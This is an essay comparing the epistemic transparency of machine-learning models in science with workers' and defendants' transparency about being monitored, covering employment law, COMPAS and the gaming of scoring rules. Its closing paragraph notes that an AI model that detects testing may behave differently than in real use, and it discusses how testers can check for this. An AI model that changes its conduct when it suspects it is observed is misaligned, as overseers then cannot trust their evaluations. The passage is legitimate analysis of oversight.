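Part of the disagreement is about the word "understanding". Räz and Beisbart grant that networks, like a classification of species, can improve our grasp of how things in a domain are related without explaining why anything happens. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* also makes the answer depend on what it means for a model to provide understanding. Sullivan's claim is much easier to defend if understanding doesn't require explanation, but one of her own examples is why cities are segregated, and answering that question does require an explanation.

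### Internal and external opacity

Sullivan later gave transparency a larger role in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*. She argues that as inductive risk increases, it becomes harder to solve both the external problem of opacity, which concerns a model's link to the world, and the internal problem, which concerns how the model behaves. Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and it matters more when the mistake would do serious harm.

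Suppose a saliency map suggests that the skin network relies on the ragged edge of a mole. A researcher looking for ideas can accept this provisionally, because she would lose only a few weeks if it were wrong. A hospital that wants to teach doctors to ignore moles with smooth edges needs better evidence that ragged edges indicate cancer (the external problem) and that the network used them (the internal one).

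Sullivan still regards opacity as largely an external problem, and says that the inner details of a model matter less than the higher-level features it relies on. Her view is therefore close to Räz and Beisbart's, since somebody has to find out what those features are. But they disagree about how much more scientists need to know.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, raises another objection to the comparison with Schelling. She treats trained models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without deriving them from an underlying theory. For example, a formula fitted to a harbour's records can predict high tide without mentioning the Moon. Deep Patient resembles that formula more than it resembles Schelling's model. If so, better evidence for the link might show that a regularity is real without showing what causes it.

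### Emulators in cosmology

Cosmologists use trained models in a way that avoids many of these problems. To study how galaxies and other structures formed, they run N-body simulations, which represent matter as particles that attract one another through gravity. They compare the simulated clustering with telescope surveys to infer quantities such as the density of matter. Testing every combination of ten possible values for each of five unknown quantities would require 100,000 simulations, each of which might follow more than 16 million particles.

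Katrin Heitmann and her colleagues ran only 37 simulations, with carefully spaced parameter values, and fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the results for the values in between. This "emulator" predicted the clustering of matter in ten test universes to within 1%. Another group used a neural network, which covered a wider range of possibilities but needed roughly ten times as many training simulations.

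The philosopher Helen Meskhidze argues that such emulators can contribute to understanding. They contain no law of gravity, but cosmologists know the physics they leave out and have good reason to ignore it for this purpose, so she doesn't regard the emulators as black boxes. An emulator can help explain why our universe has its particular distribution of matter by identifying the values that would produce it. But to explain why structures form across a wide range of values, cosmologists have to go back to the simulations and the theory of gravity.

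Her case fits Sullivan's view well, because cosmologists can check the link between emulator and simulation by running another simulation. However, the explanation comes from the simulations, and the emulator reduces the computation needed to reach it. Meskhidze also goes too far in saying that emulators have functional transparency because users know whether an emulator is a Gaussian process or a neural network. By that standard Deep Patient would have it too, but Creel used the term to mean knowledge of the algorithm that a network has learned.

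*‘Deep learning’ provides insights into cosmological structure formation* (2021), from the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics, states that N-body simulations are accurate but "do not provide a straightforward physical understanding" of how structures arise. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the mass of a halo, a clump of dark matter, from the state of the early universe. When they replaced the detailed starting data with averages over spheres, the predictions were about as good. They concluded, without decoding the network's weights, that these averages carry most of the relevant information.

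A later study relied more on the network's internal structure. It forced the network to compress each halo's density profile into a few numbers, then compared those numbers with the halo's history. One number matched how fast the halo had recently been growing, although the training data contained no histories. In its account of this work, the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics says scientists can trust such tools only if they understand how the tools reach their predictions.

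An emulator also has no physical laws to apply when conditions change. *Simple lessons from complex learning* describes a network trained on N-body simulations that "fails completely" for a family of starting conditions unlike those in its training data. A simulation would have applied the law of gravity to those conditions too.

### Learned cloud formulas in a warmer climate

Climate scientists want to predict a climate that nobody has observed, so they can't avoid new conditions. In *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?*, Kawamleh (2021) doubts neural networks that model clouds because they are hard to test and because of how they behave in a warmer climate.

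Scientists can test the assumptions behind the physically based formulas that these networks replace. One common assumption was that cumulus clouds form only where the air is unstable. Observations published in 1979 showed that instability was lower when these clouds were more active, so scientists had reason to put less trust in models that assumed this. A network contains no such assumption, so scientists have to judge it mainly by how well its output fits the data. Kawamleh considers a good fit weak evidence because developers train the network to fit a cloud simulation that others have already tuned to fit observations.

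Her main example is a network that Stephan Rasp and his colleagues trained in 2018 on 140 million samples, about a year of output from a model that simulates clouds in detail. It reproduced the average climate well. When the researchers warmed the simulated sea surface, the network ran stably up to 3 degrees of warming, but at 4 degrees the belt of tropical rain became blurred. Kawamleh lists three other studies in which learned models failed to generalise. She says the networks failed because they don't represent the physical processes.

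The network may also fail in a warmer climate because its inputs lie outside the range of its training data. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so at the same relative humidity, air that is 4 degrees warmer contains about 31% more vapour (1.07^4 ≈ 1.31). If the network's input is the absolute amount of vapour, many values will lie outside that range. If the input is relative humidity, the warming in this example doesn't change it. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021) reports that physically informed changes to the inputs help networks generalise across climates. Such a network still has no equations for rising air, so the missing processes can't be the whole reason for the failures. Kawamleh could fairly reply that scientists needed physical knowledge to choose the right inputs.

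Researchers are still working on how to make learned formulas extrapolate. *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering and evaluation* (2025) says that such formulas "often demonstrate limited extrapolation capabilities" and tests two remedies: using relative humidity and training on data from a warmer simulated climate. *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) combines a network with a conventional formula, which gets more weight where the network is less confident.

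Other results are more encouraging. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) reports on decade-long runs of the climate model ICON with a learned formula for the small-scale physics of clouds. These runs test the formula's stability but don't show that it would work in a much warmer world. *climt-paraformer* (2026) cites a decade-long simulation with learned clouds that its developers describe as "generalized to a warm climate", which counts against any claim that these networks must fail. Communications of the ACM quotes the climate scientist Tom Beucler as saying that machine learning brings simulated extreme rainfall much closer to that in a high-resolution model. But this is agreement with another model, and Kawamleh's point about tuning still applies.

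### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Sullivan compared equally opaque networks with different links to the phenomena they model. To test whether opacity matters, researchers would have to vary the opacity and keep the links the same. They could give two groups of dermatologists the same network, test scores and medical literature, and give only one group a well-tested account of the features that the network uses. Both groups would then predict something new about melanoma, such as which unusual moles will prove malignant, and biopsies would show who was right. Equal accuracy would support Sullivan. If the informed group did better, that would support Räz and Beisbart's view that understanding the network improves our understanding of the disease.

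A 2025 study of dusty plasma, a charged gas with small solid particles floating in it, suggests that the second result is more likely when scientists are looking for a new explanation. Wentao Yu and colleagues built physical knowledge into the structure of their model so that they could read the forces between particles from it. After training it on the particles' movements, they found that some common theoretical assumptions were wrong. They also used the model to infer the particles' masses in two independent ways, and the estimates agreed. The model predicted the forces very accurately, so it doesn't fit the trade-off between prediction and understanding that the philosopher Chirimuuta finds in neuroscience. If it had only predicted where the particles would go, the physicists would have had much more trouble working out which assumptions to give up.

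Particle physicists could face a harder version of this problem. In *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, Boge and de Regt discuss evidence that networks may acquire complex physical concepts on their own. If a network uses a concept that no physicist has, someone must work out what the concept is before anyone can collect evidence linking it to the world. Sullivan's approach works best when scientists already know which features to look for, as they did with moles.

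Kawamleh's claim needs a different test. Researchers could fit a neural network and a conventional cloud formula to the same present-day data, then compare both with a detailed cloud simulation at 2, 4 and 6 degrees of warming. If the network matched the simulation as closely as the formula did, scientists would have less reason to think reliable predictions require representing the physical processes. They would still need evidence that the simulation correctly predicts clouds in a warmer world.

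## How transparency about being monitored differs

Climate scientists who study a learned cloud formula want to know how it works. An office worker may instead want to know whether the software on her laptop is recording her. Her question is about surveillance transparency, a convenient label for people's ability to know that someone is monitoring them, how, and why. Lawyers usually speak of "notice", and many writers just say "transparency", the same word they would use for the cloud formula.

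Surveillance transparency also differs from exposure, which means being visible to a watcher, whether or not one knows it. A shopper who walks past a hidden camera is exposed. If the shop puts up a sign explaining who films her and why, she gains surveillance transparency but is as exposed as before.

### Bentham's Panopticon

In the 1780s the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison called the Panopticon. He placed the cells around the edge of a circular building and an inspector's lodge in the middle. Light from the outer windows made each prisoner visible from the lodge, while blinds hid the inspector. A prisoner could always see the lodge and so knew he could be watched, but he could not tell whether anyone inside was looking at him.

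Suppose one inspector watches 100 cells, one at a time, and divides his time equally among them. He watches each prisoner for about 14 minutes a day. Since no prisoner knows when he is being watched, Bentham expected them all to behave as if the inspector were always watching.

The prisoners have only partial surveillance transparency. They know that the inspector may be watching, where he watches from, and what he wants to prevent. They don't know when he is looking, and the design depends on this uncertainty, because prisoners who could predict his attention would behave well for only 14 minutes a day.

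If the inspector in a panopticon went home unnoticed, the prisoners would go on behaving, but they would be wrong about being watched. A dummy camera has the same effect on shoplifters, who believe they are being watched when they aren't. Neither case is surveillance transparency, which requires knowledge, because a false belief isn't knowledge.

Bentham also wanted the public to be free to visit the lodge and watch the inspector, so the inspector would be exposed too. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has argued that public demands for transparency are in general a form of surveillance.

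The Panopticon is easy to understand. A prisoner who has seen the floor plan could explain how it works and what would change if someone took down the blinds. The only thing he doesn't know is whether the inspector is watching him at a given moment. The inspector could easily tell him, but deliberately withholds this information.

### Five points of comparison

The prisoner's problem and the climate scientist's differ on five points.

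| | Epistemic transparency | Surveillance transparency |
|---|---|---|
| What people learn | How a process produces its results | That someone is monitoring them, how, and why |
| Who has to learn it | Whoever uses, checks or depends on the process | The monitored people themselves |
| What stands in the way | Complexity | Concealment |
| What removes the obstacle | Analysis | Disclosure |
| What counts as success | Understanding | Awareness |

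"Understanding" is shorthand here, since Humphreys asks for knowledge of every relevant step and Beisbart for understanding why the outcome arose. The other entries also need qualification.

People can often rely on others to understand a process for them. A police officer can rely on a certifier who has studied the robot she uses, as Schmidt and Blatt propose. Awareness of being monitored is harder to delegate. If an employer tells a regulator that it reads its employees' messages, the regulator may be able to protect the employees, but they still don't know about the monitoring.

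Concealment can also hinder understanding, which is why Burrell counts secrecy among the sources of opacity. Complexity, in turn, can make a disclosure ineffective. An employer might mention its keystroke logging once, in the middle of a 10,000-word privacy policy that takes 40 minutes to read. Few employees will learn about the logging, even though the policy discloses it.

The remedies differ most in who can apply them. A watcher can end concealment immediately by telling people they are being monitored, but nobody else can do so unless they discover the monitoring. Analyzing a simulation or machine learning model can take years and may fail, but researchers can often do it without the developer's help. For a method like LIME, they only need to be able to run the model.

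Different questions also test for the two kinds of success. To find out whether an employee is aware of the monitoring, one could ask her whether the software recorded her last Wednesday. To find out whether she understands how it rates her, one would have to ask something like Hills's questions about altered cases, such as what her rating would have been if she had finished two more tasks.

### A productivity score

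Automated monitoring of this kind is common. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2025), in *AI at Work*, cite an OECD survey in which more than 70% of managers said their companies had an automated tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating staff.

Suppose that an insurance company gives each of its claims handlers a daily productivity score, and that a manager reviews anyone who scores below 75. In the simple version, the program uses a formula that someone in the company wrote:

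score = 5 × claims closed + 2 × hours active at the keyboard

A handler who closes 12 claims and is active for 6 hours scores 60 + 12 = 72. In the complicated version, a neural network calculates the score from several hundred measurements, such as her typing rhythm and the order in which she opens programs. Its developers trained it on past employees' records and the ratings their managers gave them. The network also gives her 72, but nobody can explain why those measurements lead to that score.

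The company can run either version with or without telling her, which makes four cases.

| | Understood scoring (the formula) | Opaque scoring (the network) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed monitoring | The worker knows what the software records and why she scored 72. She can work out that one more claim would have given her 77. The employer knows all this too. | The worker knows what the software records and that she scored 72, but not why. The employer doesn't know why either. |
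| Covert monitoring | The worker doesn't know that the software or the score exists. The employer knows that she scored 72 and could explain it. | The worker doesn't know that the software or the score exists. The employer knows that she scored 72 but couldn't explain it. |

A worker who is told about monitoring that uses a neural network has surveillance transparency, but nobody has epistemic transparency. If the monitoring is covert and uses the formula instead, the employer has epistemic transparency and the worker has no surveillance transparency.

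Most workers can't tell the two covert cases apart, because both look like an ordinary working day until, perhaps, a manager calls them in to discuss their performance. They can't ask how the score works if they have never heard of it, so it makes no difference to them yet whether anyone could answer. The cases differ for the employer, because it can use the formula, when there is one, to find out whether the score is penalising people for taking on difficult claims.

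Improving one kind of transparency also leaves the other unchanged. If the company announces the monitoring, the network doesn't become any easier to explain. If the company keeps the monitoring secret and pays interpretability researchers to work out what the network responds to, it will understand the network's score better, but its workers still won't know about the monitoring. The added epistemic transparency then widens the gap between what the employer knows and what the workers know.

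The table leaves out a common situation in which the company announces the monitoring and uses the simple formula but refuses to reveal that formula. The worker is told only that she scored 72, so she can't tell whether her employer is unwilling to explain the score or, as with the neural network, unable to. The remedy is different, however, because the company could explain the formula's score by showing her one line of arithmetic, while it has nothing comparable to show for the network.

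### Notice in Bărbulescu v. Romania

European law has separate but partly overlapping duties for the two kinds of transparency. In *Case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered an employer's failure to warn its staff clearly about monitoring.

Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer in Bucharest whose employer had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. The company banned personal use of its computers but didn't mention in its rules that it might monitor messages. On 3 July 2007 the Bucharest office circulated a notice about a colleague who had lost her job, partly because of her private use of the internet, and warned employees that "your misconduct will be carefully monitored and punished". Two days later the company began to record Bărbulescu's messages in real time. He signed the notice between 3 and 13 July, possibly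 after the recording had started.

On the afternoon of 13 July the company sent him charts showing that he used the internet more than his colleagues did. He answered that he had used Messenger only for work. Fifty minutes after the first summons, the company presented him with 45 pages of messages he had exchanged with his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. It dismissed him on 1 August.

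The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. In January 2016 a smaller chamber of the European Court found no violation of his rights, by six votes to one, but in September 2017 the Grand Chamber disagreed by eleven votes to six. Since his employer was a private company, the question was whether Romania had protected his right to respect for his private life and correspondence, and the majority held that it had not. The Romanian courts had failed to establish whether he had received prior notice that the company might monitor his messages, and had ignored that he didn't know the nature or extent of the monitoring.

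According to the judgment, a warning should normally be clear about the nature of the monitoring and must come before the monitoring begins. Much like Bentham's prisoners, Bărbulescu had reason to think after the notice of 3 July that somebody might be watching, but he could not know that they could read what he wrote to his fiancée. The Court regards reading the content of messages as much more intrusive than tracking when and to whom people send them, and it wants employees to know in advance if their employer may read their messages. Employees therefore need some knowledge of how they may be monitored, as well as knowing that they may be.

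A proper warning alone doesn't make monitoring lawful. The Court lists five further considerations, including whether the employer has legitimate reasons and whether it could have used a less intrusive method. The six dissenting judges accepted these general principles but found it difficult to see how Bărbulescu could have had a reasonable expectation of privacy on the facts of the case.

No one in the case had trouble understanding how the monitoring worked. The charts compared how much people used the internet, and the transcript consisted of ordinary messages. His situation was therefore close to the covert case with the simple formula, and an explanation of the charts would not have helped him.

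### Notice under the GDPR and the AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 13 covers data that an organisation collects from the person herself, for instance by logging what she types. Article 14 covers data it gets from elsewhere, such as customers' ratings of her work. Both articles require the organisation to tell her what it wants the data for, and Article 14 also requires it to tell her where the data came from. It must do this at the time of collection under Article 13, and normally within a month of getting the data under Article 14.

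The same articles contain a small duty to explain. *The right to be informed*, by the Irish Data Protection Commission, lists the existence of any automated decision-making among the required information, together with "meaningful information about how decisions are made". The text of the GDPR therefore doesn't completely separate notice from explanation. But the insurance company has to give this information before it has calculated any score, so it can describe in general how the program rates people but can't yet tell a claims handler why she got 72 on a particular Tuesday.

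Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. The European Commission's *Article 26*, a page of its online guide to the Act, gives the wording from before an amendment in July 2026. Under that wording, employers must tell workers that they "will be subject to the use of the high-risk AI system", but the paragraph doesn't require employers to explain how the system works, including how it scores workers.

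"High-risk" is a legal category that includes many systems for monitoring and evaluating workers. The European Commission's *Employment*, a list of examples, describes one system that combines lawyers' billing hours, speed of work and responsiveness to emails into a score that decides which cases they get. Another gives online tutors a performance score based on students' ratings, completed lessons and punctuality. If a tutor's score stays below 4 out of 5 for three straight weeks, the system suspends her account for a month. A tutor who knows this rule can predict that she will be suspended if her score stays at 3.9, but she may still not know how much starting a lesson late lowers her score.

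The insurance company's neural network would very probably also count as high-risk. The simple formula probably wouldn't, because the AI Act isn't meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. A company that secretly used the formula could still violate the GDPR, which applies to personal data whatever kind of program processes them.

Employers don't have to comply with Article 26(7) yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, came into force a few days earlier. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, to 2 December 2027.

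### Explanation, and why a formula is not enough

A person who already knows that a program has assessed her can ask for an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles her to meaningful information about "the logic involved" in automated decisions. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises a judgment on what this means in practice.

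An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment of the customer's creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer knew about the assessment but not how it was made, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided enough information. A second Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to do.

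The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm alone doesn't meet this standard, because it isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result.

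The productivity score shows why the Court was right to separate disclosure from explanation. Suppose the neural network has 200,000 weights, which would fill 400 pages if printed at 500 to a page. If the company gave the claims handler all of them, it would have concealed nothing, but she would be no closer to knowing why she scored 72. Disclosing the simple formula would help her much more, though she would also need her own figures, the 12 claims and the 6 hours, to check the result.

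The Court's suggestion about different data resembles Hills's questions about altered cases, but it requires less. The company could change the handler's record from 12 closed claims to 13, run the network again and tell her the new score, even if no one understood how the network produced either score. Beisbart denied that scientists come to understand a simulation just by rerunning it in this way.

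The company would find it much harder to describe the principles it "actually applied". A LIME explanation might show that the number of closed claims mattered most, but it describes the network's behaviour near her record, not its procedure. If the Court's phrase means the network's real procedure, nobody can currently provide that for a large model. The methods that Creel and Zednik discuss may be good enough if the phrase means something looser, such as which data counted and roughly how much. That looser account is often enough for a worker who wants to contest a score, provided she can trust that the list of data is complete.

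A company may also object that an explanation would reveal its trade secrets. The Court said the company must then give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An expert may therefore understand a score that the person it describes does not. This solution would make little sense for notice of monitoring, because telling a judge about secret monitoring does not make the worker aware of it.

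Which scores the right covers is not entirely clear, since it mainly concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, described by the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice held that a credit score itself counts as such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. If the insurance company buys its scores from an outside firm and dismisses everyone who stays below 75, a claims handler could make a good case that she has the right to an explanation. Her case would be much weaker if her manager only glances at the score before an annual review.

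### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act could help in some cases where a manager makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision it made "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision affects her legally or in a similarly significant way, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

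The insurance company could perhaps meet this duty without being able to explain the network. It might tell a dismissed handler that her manager relied mostly on her average score of 72, and to a lesser extent on two customer complaints. That would explain the decision and the network's role in it, but the 72 would remain opaque. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, demands more in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026). It says that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, and it is difficult to challenge a score without knowing how the network produced it.

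The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the GDPR is therefore likely to limit the right's practical effect.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which generally applies the Act from 2 August 2026 but postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right to an explanation formally exists already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which is postponed. A worker who asked for an explanation today might be told that no employment system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

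Even then, many systems may stay outside the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Under Article 111, these rules apply to systems already in use before the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. If the insurance company started using its neural network in November 2027 and never changed its design significantly, it would apparently owe its claims handlers neither notice under Article 26(7) nor an explanation under Article 86. They would have to rely on the GDPR and national law for both.

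## Whether the two kinds of transparency can be kept apart

The insurance company could announce its monitoring without explaining its score, or study the score without announcing the monitoring. The two kinds of transparency are harder to separate when people are part of the process being studied. A scientist who asks why the sea ice in a climate model is too bright may need the notes of the colleague who made it brighter, and those notes will also show her how carefully he worked. He may work differently if he expects others to read them.

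### Experts who must explain themselves

In *Trust and Transparency*, one of her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, Onora O'Neill argued that transparency can increase deception as well as trust. People who know that the public will read everything they write may write less honestly. Head teachers, for instance, may write references so bland that nobody learns anything from them.

In O'Neill's account, experts go on acting for their real reasons and invent others for publication. C. Thi Nguyen's epistemic intrusion argument, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, is that demands for transparency can do further damage by changing what experts do. When experts must justify themselves to the public, they often can't give their actual reasons, because only other experts could follow them. They therefore look for reasons that outsiders will accept, and this distorts what they say and do. A skilled paediatrician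 can see at a glance that a baby is ill, from its skin tone, movements and eye contact. If she may act only on what she can justify on a form, she has to ignore some of what she sees.

Nguyen's main example is Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors. For years it based its ratings mostly on overhead, the money a charity spends on its own staff and administration. In an invented example, two charities each receive £1 million for mosquito nets. The first spends 5% on overhead and £950,000 on nets, but it can't afford a logistics manager, and half the nets rot in a warehouse. The second spends 20% on staff and storage and gets 90% of its nets to families. The first would get the better rating, even though it delivers £475,000 worth of nets and the second delivers £720,000 worth.

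Donors liked the overhead figure because they could understand it, and they knew too little about charities to see its flaws. Nguyen admits he used it himself for years.

He distinguishes several ways experts respond to such pressure. A charity might disguise its overhead, which is the deception O'Neill describes. It might keep overhead below some limit and otherwise follow its own judgement. It might pursue low overhead to attract donations, while still weighing this against its other aims. In the worst case, its managers come to believe that low overhead is what makes a charity good. Something similar happened at American law schools, where administrators at first treated a magazine's rankings as one consideration among several. Within a decade, most seem to have made the rankings their main goal.

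Nguyen's second argument concerns what he calls intimate reasons, which only members of a community can fully grasp. He watched a university fund a support programme for LGBTQ+ students and hire mostly people who shared the students' experience to run it. The staff wanted a space open only to those students. The administrators who had to approve the plan understood the staff's reasons but gave them little weight, and regarded the space as discriminatory. In Nguyen's view, the university had recognised the staff's special knowledge and then made them justify themselves to people who lacked it.

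This example is less clear than the charities, because the administrators may have had a valid concern about discrimination. When outsiders can't appreciate an expert's reason, they will struggle to tell whether it is a good one or a prejudice. Nguyen accepts this. Philosophy departments used to hire people on an intuitive sense of who was good at philosophy, which favoured white men, and it took plain numbers to demonstrate such bias. He therefore wants to keep transparency as an occasional check on experts rather than a permanent regime.

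### Reading a program and watching its programmers

Neither argument counts against understanding a computation as such. A charity manager may change her plans because donors will read her accounts, but a finished weather model does the same arithmetic whether or not anyone examines its weights. Similarly, when researchers worked out how a small network adds numbers, their analysis did not change how the network adds them.

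The people who build the program do have such reasons. Nguyen notes that someone who downloads open-source code usually wants only the code and isn't judging its author. But publishing code so that others can understand the program also lets them judge the programmer, and opponents of climate science have used published research to harass scientists. A modeller who fears this might remove a cloud setting that she chose from long experience, because she couldn't defend it in a sentence. Her model would then be easier to justify but might give worse forecasts.

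This is the strongest argument that the two kinds of transparency can't be kept apart. It shows that opening a program to everybody can amount to surveillance of its authors, but not that every way of understanding the program does. The Dark Energy Survey's scientists were checking one another's work when they compared two versions of their software, but as colleagues they could recognise a good reason for an unusual choice. Nguyen agrees that oversight by fellow experts is the gentlest kind, although even experts in the same field can misunderstand one another.

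The public can sometimes trust experts without seeing their reasoning or their code. Nguyen says that a field has a litmus test if outsiders can recognise success in it, as they can when a bridge stays up. Weather forecasting has one, so ECMWF's developers can earn the public's trust even if their working notes are private and their network is opaque. Climate modellers have no such test for their long-term predictions, so they face more pressure to explain themselves.

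### COMPAS and proprietary secrecy

COMPAS is one of the programs that produce the risk scores used by some American courts. Doboszewski and Elder cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who separates secrecy from complexity much as Burrell does. COMPAS is a black box because a company owns it, and its documentation indicates that it isn't too complex to understand.

The secrecy of the COMPAS formula is a borderline case between the two kinds of transparency. A defendant who knows that COMPAS has scored him doesn't need to be told so, but he lacks an explanation of the score, which is a matter of epistemic transparency. He lacks it because of concealment, the usual obstacle to surveillance transparency. The company could remove much of this obstacle by publishing the formula.

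A Wisconsin judge consulted a COMPAS score when sentencing Eric Loomis, who objected that he couldn't find out how the program weighed its inputs. The state's supreme court upheld his sentence in 2016. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, was in a worse position. After a parole board turned him down, he discovered that someone had answered a question on his COMPAS form wrongly. He couldn't show how much the mistake mattered because he didn't know the weight of that answer, and disclosure of the formula would have been enough to tell him.

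But the formula wouldn't show how often the scores are wrong, or for whom. Reporters at ProPublica investigated this in 2016 without the formula. They obtained the scores of people arrested in a Florida county and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. Among those who were not, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

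Both claims can be true, as an invented example with two groups of 100 people shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 75 | 25 |
| Rearrested among those rated high risk | 45 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| Rearrested among those rated low risk | 5 of 25 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| Rated high risk among those not rearrested | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

A high rating means a 60% chance of rearrest in either group. But among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are about four times as likely to have had a high rating as those in group B. This happens because 50% of group A is rearrested, compared with 30% of group B, and where the police patrol may explain part of that gap. Nobody could learn this from the formula alone, and even with all the figures, people would still have to decide which kind of equality matters more.

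Despite his doubts about transparency, Nguyen supports it for COMPAS because a bad score has serious consequences and developers have to make moral choices, such as whether to use data on poverty that would improve the predictions but seem to violate equality before the law. Machine learning experts have no special authority on fairness, unlike a logistics manager, who knows more than donors do about delivering nets.

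Rudin has also argued that a few simple rules about age, sex and previous offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS. If so, courts could replace COMPAS with rules that any defendant can read, with little loss of accuracy.

### Would people game a published rule?

Agencies often defend secrecy by saying that people who know a rule will game it, improving their score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. IEET's *Big Data, Predictive Algorithms and the Virtues of Transparency (Part One)*, a post from a technology-ethics institute, gives the example of the American tax authority, which uses data mining to help choose whom to audit. If the authority published the traits it looks for, some tax cheats would avoid showing them.

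The insurance company's productivity formula is easy to game. The claims handler scored 72 and needs 75 to avoid a review. If she knows the formula, she can buy a gadget that taps a key every minute, record 8 active hours instead of 6, and score 60 + 16 = 76 without doing any more work. She could also avoid the review by closing a thirteenth claim, which is presumably what the company wants. Keeping the formula secret would make the gadget trick harder to discover, but the underlying fault is that the formula counts keyboard time as work.

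Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game such programs in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. People can rarely falsify the data, so they usually have to change the behaviour that the data record. Sometimes that is good, as when a borrower learns that lenders count late payments, starts paying on time, and so becomes a better risk. A defendant can't change his age or his past arrests, though he might slant his interview answers if he knew which ones counted.

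In *Transparent predictions* (2013), the legal scholar Tal Zarsky examined several reasons for wanting transparency about government predictions, including that outside experts could help make them more accurate. Since some outsiders would rather sabotage the program, he suggested disclosing its details only to a trusted group of experts. IEET calls this banal because agencies already share secrets with people they have vetted. It adds that vetted people can still leak those secrets, as Edward Snowden did with documents from the US National Security Agency. Nguyen would add that the public must still decide whether to trust the chosen experts.

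Limited disclosure could still have helped Rodríguez. An independent expert with access to the formula could have recalculated his score with the corrected answer and told the parole board the result, without publishing anything that other prisoners could exploit.

Zarsky also divides prediction into three stages: collecting data, analysing them, and using the result. This division helps to separate the two kinds of transparency. If a tax authority tells people which records it collects, they know about the monitoring but, as IEET observes, may still not know why it selected them. To learn why, they need information about the analysis, which is also the information that would help a cheat most. The risk of gaming is therefore a reason to withhold details of the scoring rule, but usually a poor reason to hide that scoring takes place. Covert investigations are an exception, because a suspect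 who learns that the police are tapping his phone will stop using it.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warn that appeals to gaming and trade secrets can also mask a decision-maker's self-interest. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts on behalf of others also has their own interests. For example, an agency that bought a bad program may prefer secrecy because the errors would embarrass it, and outsiders can't tell this motive from a real fear that people will game the rule. This seems a good reason to make the agency show an independent body how people would do so.

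Some ethicists regard transparency as a duty that weightier duties can override, especially the duty not to harm people. On this view, police may refuse to tell a journalist what makes their number-plate cameras fail, because the refusal doesn't harm the journalist and the answer would help drivers fleeing a crime. A defendant who asks what went into his risk score has a much stronger claim, because he may need the answer to avoid an unfair prison sentence. If nobody can explain a program's decisions, courts shouldn't use it for sentencing.

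Disclosure can also harm the people whom a program has scored. Chicago's police once used a program that ranked people by their risk of being involved in gun violence, as victims or perpetrators. Publishing the list would have exposed everyone on it to employers and neighbours. The police could instead have published the method and privately told each person their own score. Residents would then have understood the program better, and the people on the list would have known that the police were scoring them, without anyone else learning that they were on it.

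### When the monitored party is a model

The monitored party may be a trained model, such as one that carries out tasks on a company's computers. Logs record its actions, such as the files it opened and the messages it sent. To learn how it arrived at those actions, people need an account of its computation, which researchers can so far give only in part for large models. If the model can detect that someone is testing it, it may act differently in tests than in ordinary use, which makes a clean test log weaker evidence of what it will do later. Testers therefore have a reason to withhold from a model the kind of notice that employers owe their staff. An account of the computation might reveal whether signs of a test affect the model's output, but testers can also check this without such an account by adding or removing those signs and comparing what the model does.
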